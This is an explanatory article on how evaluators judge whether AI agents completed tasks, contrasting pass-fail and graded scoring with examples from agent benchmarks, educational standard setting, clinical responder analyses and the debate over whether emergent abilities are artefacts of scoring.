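# Pass-fail and graded judgments of whether an AI system completed a task

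## What does it mean to say that an AI system completed a task?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It carries out work over many steps, such as opening files, running software and looking things up, and then delivers a result. Evaluators can judge that result in two ways. A pass-fail judgment records whether the agent completed the task to the required standard. A graded judgment is a score on a scale with more than two values, such as 0 to 100 or the share of checks passed. Developers use both to compare models and to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and businesses use them to decide what work to give to agents. Educational testers faced the same choice with students decades earlier, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

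Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile its accounts at the end of a month. That means comparing the company's ledger with outside records, mainly bank statements, and explaining every difference. A reviewer checks the finished workbook on ten points, such as whether the closing balance matches the bank's figure and whether each unmatched payment has an explanation. Nine points pass, but on the tenth, the agent supported a customer's payment with the company's own list of receipts, and the reviewer wanted the bank statement.

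"Failed" is a correct report of this work if the company requires all ten points to hold. "90%" is correct as a count. "Good enough to send after a correction" is also correct if someone can fetch the bank statement in five minutes and the payment turns out to be on it. Someone could read the workbook accurately and give any of these reports. A company that plans to file the agent's work without reading it should care about whether it failed, while a manager with an accountant nearby may only need to know that it is good enough to send after a correction.

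The first two reports are different summaries of the same ten results. Each check scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The graded score is the average, (9 × 1 + 0) / 10 = 0.9. The all-or-nothing verdict is the product of the ten scores, so one failed check makes it 0. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, reports both figures from one set of checks, but weights the checks in the graded score.

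Real evaluations of accounting work look much like this. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models fill in 45 audit workpapers eight times each. Workpapers are the spreadsheets in which auditors record their procedures and conclusions. Each has ten scored checks on average and passes only if it meets every one that applies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.84% of the checks and passed 69.17% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 90.95% and passed 43.61% of the time. Much of the gap between each model's two rates comes from requiring every check to be met. An agent that meets each of ten checks independently with probability 0.9584 meets all ten about 65% of the time, and one with probability 0.9095 does so about 39% of the time. The observed pass rates are a little higher, as one would expect if errors cluster in the same workpapers.

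The same study also supports the third kind of report. It concludes that experts still have to review the agents' work and correct it where necessary before use, and it warns that a pass does not rule out errors in parts of the workpaper that no check covers. But the agents' median times were seven to twelve minutes, compared with an estimated two to twelve hours for auditors (before senior review and rework), so a draft with one mistake may still be worth having.

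The reviewer's ten points form a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a piece of work. For example, a reconciliation task in *OfficeTown* (2026) gives the agent 35 files and has a rubric of 13 criteria, with the critical and major ones labeled. Some criteria need only an automated test, a short program that recomputes a total or confirms that a file has the right columns. Others need a human judge, here an accountant, who can tell whether an explanation makes sense. Many evaluators now use a model judge for these criteria, a second language model that receives the work and the rubric and returns a verdict or a score on each criterion. Mercor (2026), a company that builds benchmarks, reports that its model judge for accounting tasks agrees with expert graders 97% of the time.

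### Where a threshold can enter

Someone has to decide what counts as good enough, and can do so for a single criterion, a whole task, or a suite of tasks.

Whether a closing balance agrees with the bank's figure depends on whether it must agree to the cent or to the dollar. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on an archive of scanned financial records, accepts a dollar answer within $1.00 of the right one, even if the agent misread the cents. Where a criterion needs judgment, the boundary between pass and fail is less definite. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products, and had a model judge score each component of the result from 1 to 5. Any component scoring below 3 fails the task. The "90%" in the reconciliation therefore rests on ten smaller pass-fail decisions. A reviewer with a looser standard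 of evidence would have accepted the list of receipts and reported 100%.

To judge the whole task, an evaluator can set a pass mark, the lowest overall score that counts as a pass. In *EverydayBench* the pass mark is 85%, and each component must also score at least 3. Huang, Wang and colleagues recomputed the results of the same 1,463 runs with different pass marks. At 75%, 53.86% of the runs pass; at 85%, 31.72%; at 95%, 7.38%. An evaluator can also base the verdict on only some of the criteria. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, an attempt passes if it meets every criterion in the two most important classes, even if it fails less important ones. Under such a rule, an attempt that meets nine of ten criteria can pass or fail, depending on which one it missed.

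A suite is a collection of tasks, and concluding from a suite score that "the model can do accounting" requires a threshold for how high and how dependable the score must be. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69.17% of single attempts at the audit workpapers, but it passed all eight attempts on only 44.44% of them. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on bookkeeping tasks that include reconciliations. The best model met 56.4% of the criteria on average. The highest share of tasks that any model solved at least once in eight attempts was 21.5%, and the highest share solved all eight times was 2.6%. Any of these figures could be used to judge whether models can reconcile accounts, and they would lead to rather different conclusions.

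Judging from a suite of tasks whether a system can do a job requires a further inference. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three suites of professional work and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. They add that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not imply that a model could take over a whole profession. Developers' safety policies also use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. A company has to infer from test scores whether its model has reached one.

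### Percentages that rest on verdicts

A benchmark's headline percentage is usually an average of pass-fail judgments, even though it looks like a graded one. According to *When Agents Fail* (2026), several well-known suites count each run as 1 or 0 and report the mean. These include SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in software, and Terminal-Bench 2, where a run counts as 1 only with full credit. In APEX-Agents, a suite of professional tasks, a model judge passes or fails each of a task's one to ten criteria, and the task passes only if all of them do. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* page gives the headline number as the share of tasks that pass on a single attempt. An agent that scores 60% there has passed 60% of the tasks, but it may have done more or less than 60% of the work.

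Pass-fail and graded scoring can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Suppose each agent reconciles the accounts of a hundred companies. The first passes nine out of ten checks for every company, while the second passes every check for fifty companies and none for the other fifty. If a task counts as complete only when every check passes, the first agent scores 0% and the second 50%. If the score is the average share of checks passed, the first scores 90% and the second 50%.

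Some suites give partial credit, which means points for the parts of a task that the agent completed. These graded scores can still depend on pass-fail checks. According to *AgentTime* (2026), PaperBench, where agents try to replicate research papers, computes its score as a weighted sum over many small pass-fail checks and has no pass rule for the task as a whole. *Bank-World* (2026), which covers banking workflows, reports both the average score and the rate of full passes, but an attempt that fails a mandatory check gets a score of zero.

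### Against a standard, or against other agents

So far every report has compared the work with a list of requirements, which testers call criterion-referenced scoring. Norm-referenced scoring compares a performance with other performances, for example by reporting that an agent did better than four-fifths of those tested. Frederiksen and White describe norm-referenced tests as tools mainly for selecting students or assessing the outcomes of teaching. The psychologist Robert Glaser argued in 1963 for criterion-referenced tests, which would show a teacher what a particular student had learned. A pass mark can be based on either kind of scoring. Cizek, in *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), gives the example of a professional examination that fails everyone who scores more than one standard deviation below the group's average, regardless of how much the group knows.

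A leaderboard encourages the norm-referenced reading, and *EverydayBench* shows that this reading depends much less on the pass mark than the pass rate does. Moving the mark from 75% to 90% cut the share of passing runs from 53.86% to 18.39%, but the order of the 19 agent configurations hardly changed. Its rank correlation with the order at the 85% mark never fell below 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. A buyer who only wants the best agent could largely ignore where the mark sits, unless they also want to know how often that agent's work will be satisfactory. In the reconciliation example, knowing that most agents do worse is of little help in deciding whether to send the workbook.

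Criterion-referenced scoring does not require a pass mark, although testers at first thought it did. Shepard, in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980), describes how they came to see a detailed specification of the test's content as the essential feature. A criterion-referenced test can estimate how much of that content someone has mastered, such as 90%, or it can sort people into those who know enough to pass and those who fail. Only the sorting requires a decision about how much is enough.

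### The standard and the number

In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered the body mass index at which an adult counts as overweight, which added twenty-nine million Americans to the category without any change in their weight. The measurement specialist Michael Kane opens a 2002 article in The Bar Examiner with this case because moving the passing score on a licensing examination has the same kind of effect. Kane distinguishes between the performance standard and the passing score, which people tend to confuse. The performance standard describes in words the level of performance that is good enough for a stated purpose. The passing score, or pass mark, is a point on the score scale that puts this description into practice.

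*EverydayBench*'s standard is that the work should meet the stated requirements, be usable for its purpose and support the important claims that need outside evidence. Its pass mark is 85% with a floor of 3. One can accept the standard and still dispute the pass mark. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie tell testers to describe the standard in words before anyone proposes a pass mark, which testers usually call a "cut score". They hold that standard setting, the procedure a panel uses to get from the description to the cut score, always involves judgment.

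Kane considers a vague standard a worse problem than an imprecise number. Everyone can agree that a lifeguard must be able to swim out and bring back an unconscious person but disagree about the distance, and the purpose of the requirement keeps that disagreement small. The purpose of a high-school mathematics test doesn't limit disagreement about the passing score in the same way, because future engineers take the same test as people who will need little beyond arithmetic, and nothing outside the test determines how much mathematics is enough.

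This explains much of the disagreement over the reconciliation. The reviewer who says "failed" probably has a standard like "the company can close its books on this workbook without anyone looking at it again". The reviewer who would send it after a correction has one like "an accountant can finish this faster than starting afresh". They may agree on all ten checks but apply different standards because they have different uses for the work, so choosing the pass mark more carefully would not settle their disagreement.

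### Is competence there or not, or a matter of degree?

Any pass mark depends on an assumption about the nature of competence. In a 1976 review, Meskauskas sorted methods of setting standards by that assumption, and both Shepard and Cizek take up the distinction. State models treat competence as something a person either has or lacks, while continuum models treat it as a quantity on which testers impose a cutoff because they need a yes-or-no result.

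Taken literally, a state model implies a pass mark of 100%, since someone who has the skill should get everything right. But competent people make mistakes, as Shepard illustrates with adults balancing a checkbook, so users of state models start from 100% and subtract an allowance for error. Shepard thinks the all-or-none picture is plausible only for very small domains, such as single-digit addition. In other domains, ability is continuous, and people just above and just below the pass mark are almost impossible to tell apart. Cizek reports a recommendation to use continuum models in most practical work, and Kane says that competence as a lawyer does not come in two categories.

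Some AI tasks seem to fit the state picture much better than a law examination does. If the task is to find the password to an account, the password either opens the account or doesn't, so nobody has to choose a pass mark. A written report on the company's finances can be better or worse in many ways, and any line between acceptable and unacceptable reports is somebody's choice. The reconciliation combines both kinds of task, because the totals either add up or don't, while explanations of the differences range from useless to excellent.

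But Meskauskas's distinction concerns the test-taker's competence, not the outcome of a single attempt. An agent might find the password for seven accounts out of ten. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, but the agent's ability to find passwords is a matter of degree. Evaluators can therefore record a password task as pass-fail without losing information and still face the continuum problem when they ask whether the agent "can" do it.

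Both pictures appear in current statistical models of test results. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference about capability and always presupposes some theory of what capability is. Nearly all AI evaluations average correct answers. Item response theory assumes a continuous ability, and the probability of a right answer rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the question. Cognitive diagnostic models are closer to the state view because they assume a set of separate skills, each of which the test-taker has either mastered or not. In a common version, someone with all the skills a question requires answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip, and someone who lacks any of them does so with probability *g*, the chance of guessing correctly. *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models* lets mastery of each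 skill take any value from 0 to 1, with all-or-none mastery as a special case.

Suppose an agent has every skill the reconciliation requires but slips on one check in twenty, at random. It will pass all ten checks 0.95¹⁰ of the time, or about 60%, so the strict rule fails a fully competent agent in about two months out of five. A score of nine out of ten could reflect such a slip. It could also mean that the agent can't tell strong evidence from weak and will cite the company's own records every month. The auditors who examined the *FinancialAuditBench* workpapers listed this error among four that kept recurring. Jo and Wilson give a general reason to take the second possibility seriously. The usual models treat errors as random noise, but the errors of AI systems often depend systematically on the wording of the question, the settings and the context. One workbook can't distinguish the two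 explanations, but several months of workbooks probably could, by showing whether the same check keeps failing.

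## What does a pass-fail result hide?

Several months of workbooks would help only if someone keeps the result of each check. If the company records only "failed" each month, it can't tell whether the agent missed the same check every time, a different one each time, or all ten.

*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports both pass-fail and graded results for agents doing the work of a research intern. Researchers wrote the benchmark's 82 tasks by hand from their own experience. In one, the agent checks a draft table of results against the experiment logs. A script runs about six tests on the finished work, and the headline score counts a task as completed only if every test passes.

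The team ran 20 agents, each a model paired with a harness, the software that lets the model open files and run commands. All 20 passed a larger share of the tests than of the tasks, by 19.1 to 35.9 percentage points. On tasks that scored 0, the agents still passed 52% to 66% of the tests on average. Here are four of the agents.

| Harness and model | Tests passed | Tasks completed | Tests passed on failed tasks |
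|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 68.3% | 65.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 52.4% | 61.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.4% | 60.5% | 54.3% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen3-Next-80B | 75.8% | 39.9% | 61.3% |

The gap is roughly the share of tasks an agent failed, multiplied by the share of tests it passed on those tasks. For Claude Opus 4.7 in the table, that is 0.317 × 0.655, or about 21 points. Weaker agents tend to have wider gaps mainly because they fail more tasks, although their failed work is usually a little less complete than that of the strongest agents.

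Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash pass almost the same share of tests, but the DeepSeek agent completes eight percentage points more of the tasks, and its failures are further from complete. Someone who can only use finished work would prefer DeepSeek, while someone who plans to repair the failures might prefer Sonnet, because it has more failures but each needs less work.

Passing most tests doesn't always mean that little work remains. In one task the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated data, which a careful reader can spot because the reported results all end in identical digits. Nearly all the agents found smaller flaws but missed the fabrication. An editor would have little use for such a review, however many tests it passed. Wang and colleagues also chose an all-or-nothing headline score because they did not want to reward attempts that look reasonable but fail to deliver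 a correct result. They use the separate tests to diagnose what went wrong.

### How many more tasks a pass-fail comparison needs

The eight-point difference between the Sonnet and DeepSeek agents is weak evidence that either is better at completing tasks. With one attempt at each of 82 tasks, chance alone typically moves a completion rate by five or six points. Testing on more tasks would help. Comparing pass rates usually takes more tasks than comparing scores, and we can calculate how many more if the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

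Suppose two agents each attempt *n* tasks and receive a score on each. Both sets of scores have the same spread, and the better agent's average is higher by a small amount *d*, measured in standard deviations. The difference between the observed averages has a sampling variance of 2/*n*. Dividing *d*² by this variance gives *nd*²/2, which measures how clearly the difference stands out from chance.

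Now suppose the analyst records only whether each score reaches a pass mark that lies *x* standard deviations above the average. Write Φ(*x*) for the share of the bell curve below the mark and φ(*x*) for the height of the curve at the mark. The pass rate is 1 − Φ(*x*). Shifting the whole curve up by *d* carries about φ(*x*)*d* of the scores over the mark, so this is the difference in pass rates that the analyst has to detect. Its sampling variance is 2Φ(*x*)(1 − Φ(*x*))/*n*. Squaring the difference, dividing by the variance and comparing the result with *nd*²/2 gives the efficiency of the pass-fail comparison:

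E(*x*) = φ(*x*)² / [Φ(*x*)(1 − Φ(*x*))]

An efficiency of 0.5 means that the pass-fail comparison needs twice as many tasks to detect the same difference equally well.

The same problem arises in drug trials, where researchers often count the patients who "responded" to a treatment instead of averaging how much everyone improved. In *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, Snapinn and Jiang (2007) calculated that a trial comparing averages needs 526 patients per group for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Their figures for comparing response rates agree closely with the formula.

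| Pass mark, in standard deviations above the average | Share passing | Efficiency | Tasks needed, as a multiple | Patients per group, from Snapinn and Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 1.6 | 827 (1.6 × 526) |
| 1 | 16% | 0.44 | 2.3 | 1,204 (2.3 × 526) |
| 2 | 2% | 0.13 | 7.6 | 4,053 (7.7 × 526) |

The formula is symmetrical, so a pass mark that 98% of attempts reach loses as much information as one that 2% reach. It also assumes a small difference between the groups, and when they differ by a full standard deviation, the multiples in Snapinn and Jiang's calculations rise to 1.6, 2.5 and 9.5.

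A pass-fail result loses information because its cutoff groups very different results together and separates nearly identical ones. If a trial defines success as losing 5% of body weight, a loss of 5.1% counts the same as a loss of 20%, while a loss of 4.9% counts the same as a gain of 10%.

These multiples are only a rough guide for AI evaluations, because a rubric with ten equally weighted checks allows only eleven possible scores, good agents often reach the top one, and evaluators usually give all agents the same tasks, which lets them compare results task by task. A difference is also sometimes easier to detect from pass rates than from averages. Snapinn and Jiang describe two groups with the same average but different spreads. If two agents both average 80% on the reconciliation and one is much more erratic, the erratic one will produce more workbooks above 95%. A pass mark of 95% would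 show this difference, which the averages hide. A full list of scores would show it too, along with the erratic agent's larger number of very bad workbooks.

A difference in pass rates is also easy to misread. Liu, Senn and Howard (2025), in *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, simulate an Alzheimer's trial in which a drug reduces every patient's decline by half a point on a symptom scale. They count the patients whose decline reached 0.75 points and report a difference of about 15 percentage points between the groups. A reader could easily conclude that the drug helped only 15 patients in every hundred, although it helped everyone equally. Similarly, a new version of an agent might have a pass rate 15 points higher because it learned to do something new, or because it got slightly better at everything and many of its workbooks had been just below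 the pass mark.

### Using the scores to answer the pass-fail question

An evaluator may still need a pass rate, because a company wants to know how many workbooks it could file without changes. The evaluator can use the scores to estimate that rate more precisely. *Analysis of responder-based endpoints* (Wason, McMenamin and Dodd, 2020) describes one way to do this, the augmented binary method.

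The example comes from cancer trials, where a patient counts as a responder if the tumours have shrunk by at least 30% and no new ones have appeared. The usual analysis gives each patient a 1 or a 0. The augmented method keeps the same definition of a responder, but first fits a joint statistical model to the percentage of shrinkage and the presence or absence of new tumours. The analyst then uses the model to give each patient a weight between 0 and 1, which depends on how close the shrinkage was to the threshold. Two patients with shrinkage of 29% and 31% and no new tumours get similar weights, whereas the usual analysis would give them 0 and 1. The average weight in each arm of the trial is the estimated response rate for that arm.

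In simulations, the average gain was equivalent to adding at least 30% more patients, and in a re-analysis of a rheumatoid arthritis trial, more than 50%. Wason and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb that reducing a score to two categories carries a sample-size penalty of at least 35%. The formula above gives a minimum of 57% for normally distributed scores. The two figures may have the same origin, since a cut at the average loses 36% of the information, and making up for that loss takes 57% more data.

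For the reconciliation, the continuous component could be the rubric score and the yes-or-no component could be whether the closing balance matches. This example uses only the score to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose 40 workbooks average 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the pass mark is 85. A bell curve with that average and spread has 31% of its area above 85, so the estimated pass rate is 31%, even if 10 or 15 of the 40 workbooks passed. By a standard approximation, this estimate is about as precise as a pass rate calculated by counting passes among 60 workbooks.

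That gain depends on the scores following a bell curve, especially near the pass mark. Wason and colleagues advise checking this first and transforming the scores if necessary. Transformation would not help with an agent that gets full marks on half its workbooks, because half the scores would still be identical. The method also takes more work to set up than counting passes, but it handles missing data better. An error in one measurement also matters less, because it no longer flips a patient close to the threshold from 0 to 1.

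A pass-fail verdict hides almost nothing when every score is close to 0 or 1, as happened on some of the research-intern tasks. On one that asks agents to detect an inflated baseline, nine of the 20 agents passed every test and eleven passed none, so the average score and the completion rate were both 45%. On another, which tests awareness of problems in data, the agents also passed 45% of the tests on average, but only one agent in twenty completed the task. An evaluator who records only verdicts can't tell whether failed agents passed most of the tests or none of them.

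### Do sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring?

A pass-fail threshold can also make steady progress look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a model's score on a task as a continuous quantity *Z* that varies from attempt to attempt, and counts the task as done when *Z* exceeds a threshold τ. The benchmark then reports the probability that *Z* > τ. As models grow, the average of *Z* can rise steadily while this probability stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

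Researchers have argued about this effect since 2022, calling it emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it from the trend in smaller models. Their examples include arithmetic, answering questions in Persian and unscrambling words. On three-digit addition, the version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1% of the answers right, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. If abilities can appear like this, a developer might train a larger model and find it can do something dangerous that smaller models showed no sign of.

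Many of the tasks involved several steps, and the evaluators gave credit only for a fully correct answer. The effect is the same as with the ten checks on an audit workpaper: a model that gets each of *L* steps right independently with probability *p* gets all of them right with probability *p*^*L*. With ten steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
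| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps and passes only if all of them succeed. A model that improves from a 0.5 to a 0.7 chance of success on each step has made a lot of progress, but its pass rate rises only from 0.1% to about 3%. Improving from 0.8 to 0.99 raises the pass rate from 11% to 90%. If one model always leads another by 0.1 per step, its lead in pass rate is half a percentage point when they are at 0.5 and 0.6, and 24 points when they are at 0.8 and 0.9. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues more generally that the choice of metric can determine whether systems appear to converge or diverge.

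In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring could account for the published jumps. They started from the well-established finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. The loss is a penalty that shrinks as the model gives more probability to the correct next token (a short piece of text, such as a digit). The probability of getting one token right is exp(−loss), so the probability of getting *L* tokens right is about exp(−*L* × loss). When they plotted this second probability against model size, the curves for long answers looked like the published jumps, even though the loss fell smoothly.

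They tested the explanation on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, where every digit has to be right, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of digits one would have to change, add or remove to reach the right answer, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance. A small test can miss this because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success will score zero on a hundred questions about nine times out of ten.

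They also examined jumps that other researchers had reported. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the emergent abilities on a hand-made list appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. Multiple-choice grading also has a threshold, because the model scores 1 if it gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared under the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use exact match or multiple-choice grading. Rescoring fixed outputs gives better evidence, since only the metric changes.

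Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images appeared suddenly. All this shows that scoring can create a jump, though they noted that it doesn't rule out real ones.

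### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in their 2022 paper. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among models whose accuracy was no better than guessing, so the small models were making progress that did not show up in their accuracy. But they considered the scoring an incomplete explanation, because on three tasks where the model writes out an answer, the jump appeared under every metric that BIG-Bench offered, including several that give partial credit.

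That reply is weaker than it looks, because a score that gives partial credit can still change sharply. BLEU, one of the metrics, counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that the model's text shares with a reference, and multiplies the four results. An answer with no matching run of four words therefore scores zero, however many shorter runs match. Schaeffer and colleagues show by simulation that BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, another of the partial-credit metrics, both fall sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

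Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, provided stronger evidence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and plotted performance against loss on the training text instead of against size. On most of their 12 test sets, performance improved from the start. On four harder ones, covering examination questions and mathematical word problems, all three models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For two of these four, the researchers repeated the analysis with two continuous measures, the Brier score and the probability assigned to the right answer, and still found the turning point.

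In Du and colleagues' curves, performance is flat and then climbs gradually rather than jumping. The Brier score was already improving before the climb, though they argue that such improvement need not mean progress on the task. Still, the result is hard to explain by thresholds in the scoring. If the probability of the right answer doesn't change while the loss on ordinary text keeps falling, the model isn't getting better at those questions.

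All of this work concerns models now far behind the best ones, but researchers have kept studying the question with better experiments. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out that training involves chance, and that published curves usually show only one training run per model size. They trained hundreds of small models at each size, identical except for the random seed, which fixes the starting values and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

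At many model sizes, the training runs fell into two clusters, one that could do the task and one that couldn't, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model at each size might see a sudden jump or a smooth line, depending on which cluster each model landed in. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. In a second experiment, they erased part of a pretrained language model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies answered at or above chance, while others scored near zero because they never learned the required answer format. The clusters again appeared in both the loss and the accuracy.

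In these experiments, the state view of competence, on which someone either has a skill or lacks it, describes a single model rather well, while the probability of acquiring the skill changes by degrees. A pass-fail record of each run would therefore lose little information. But the models were small or partly retrained, so the results may not carry over to a full training run of a frontier model, which nobody can afford to repeat hundreds of times.

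Other recent studies disagree about whether models improve abruptly. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) review several of them in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies, and found sharp transitions in how much the models learned about the people, even when measured by loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures. In contrast, Sun and Wang analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But a leaderboard mixes models with different designs and training data, so if each family of models improves abruptly at a different size, the pooled curve will be smooth.

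The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not others. It is still unclear which of the remaining jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms, and benchmark scores alone probably can't answer that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers also disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are and don't yet know whether better forecasting methods will help.

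### What the jump means to someone who needs the whole answer

A user might have good reason to care about a jump in scores even if it is entirely due to exact match. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has one wrong digit, so its edit distance is 1, but the answer is off by 7,000. An accountant who needs the total can't use that answer. If the model goes from 11% to 90% fully correct answers, it changes from useless to fairly useful for the accountant, and exact match measures this change accurately. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise treats the mirage question as partly about what a metric means for mastery of the task, as well as about the metric's mathematical form.

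The same arithmetic determines how long a task an agent can handle. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it has an even chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps without an error. That is about 7 steps at 0.9, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this kind of calculation to argue that small gains in accuracy on short tasks, which look like a slowdown, can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. It suggests that this length may track economic value better than accuracy on short tasks does.

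Current models still lose accuracy over many steps. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which asks models to write code for simulated 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through the Codex CLI harness, perhaps because a good harness lets the model find and fix its mistakes. The assumption that each step has a fixed and independent chance of error is therefore only an approximation.

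I think the word "artefact" therefore applies to an inference about the model and not to the user's experience.

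## How do educational testers set a pass mark?

An accountant may need an exact total, but most work has no such obvious pass mark, and someone has to justify choosing 70% over 80%. Educational testers have worked on this problem since at least the 1950s. They use standard setting, in which a panel of experts decides the pass mark.

### Before the panel meets

The officials who run the test first decide whether they need a pass mark. Zieky and Perie advise them to write down which decisions will depend on the mark, how people make those decisions now, and why the mark would lead to better ones. In doing so, officials sometimes find that a pass mark would achieve little. For example, classifying pupils as adequate or inadequate doesn't improve teaching unless the schools also help the pupils who fall short. Officials also don't need a pass mark if passing people who deserve to fail would do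 no harm, because they can then pass everyone.

Testers then decide how many categories to report. A pass-fail result needs one cut score. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of American pupils, needs three because it reports whether pupils reach a basic, proficient or advanced level. With graded results like these, the panel still has to decide where to set each boundary. Reporting only a raw score avoids that decision but leaves each reader to judge what is good enough.

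Teachers next write the performance standard for each level. In NAEP's description of fourth-grade reading, pupils at the basic level make simple inferences from a text, those at the proficient level also draw conclusions from it, and those at the advanced level judge it critically. The officials then approve these descriptions.

### The judges and the borderline

Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges who know the subject and what students actually learn. A panel for a high-school graduation test may also include employers. Even equally expert and well-meaning judges will disagree, so a different panel would probably choose a different mark. The organizers therefore try to pick judges who represent everyone they could have picked. Cizek notes that a larger panel also usually gives a more stable average, but it takes more of people's time. Setting marks for reading and mathematics in six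 grades takes 12 two-day meetings, or 312 days of judges' time with 13 judges at each meeting.

Before judging anything, the panel has to agree on what counts as borderline performance, which only just meets or only just misses the standard. The judges need to picture the weakest student who deserves to pass and the strongest who deserves to fail, because a typical passing student is well above the mark. Suppose the standard for the reconciliation is that the company can close its books without anyone looking at the workbook again. A borderline workbook might have correct totals and explain every difference, but include one explanation that an accountant would hesitate to accept. Once the judges agree, they practise on sample questions, and the organizers check that they understand the task.

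### An Angoff panel

The most widely used method for collecting the judgments comes from a 1971 chapter by William Angoff. Each judge estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer each question correctly. Judges who find probabilities awkward can imagine 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get the question right.

Suppose a college tests trainee bookkeepers on a reconciliation and, to keep the example short, scores only five points. Four judges give these estimates for a borderline trainee:

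| Point | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing balance matches the bank's | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Each payment is in the right month | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Each difference has an explanation | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Duplicate entries are marked | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Outside records support each payment | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
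| Total | 3.70 | 3.10 | 3.60 | 3.40 | 3.45 |

Each judge's total is the score that judge expects from a borderline trainee. The pass mark is the average of these totals, 3.45 out of 5, or 69%. Trainees can only score whole points, so they need four to pass. Rounding up makes little difference on a test with 100 questions, but on this five-point test it raises the mark from 69% to 80%.

If the five points are independent, a borderline trainee with these probabilities has a 50% chance of scoring at least four. This fits the method, under which about half of borderline candidates should pass. A college that required all five points would pass only 14% of borderline candidates, a much stricter standard than its judges had described.

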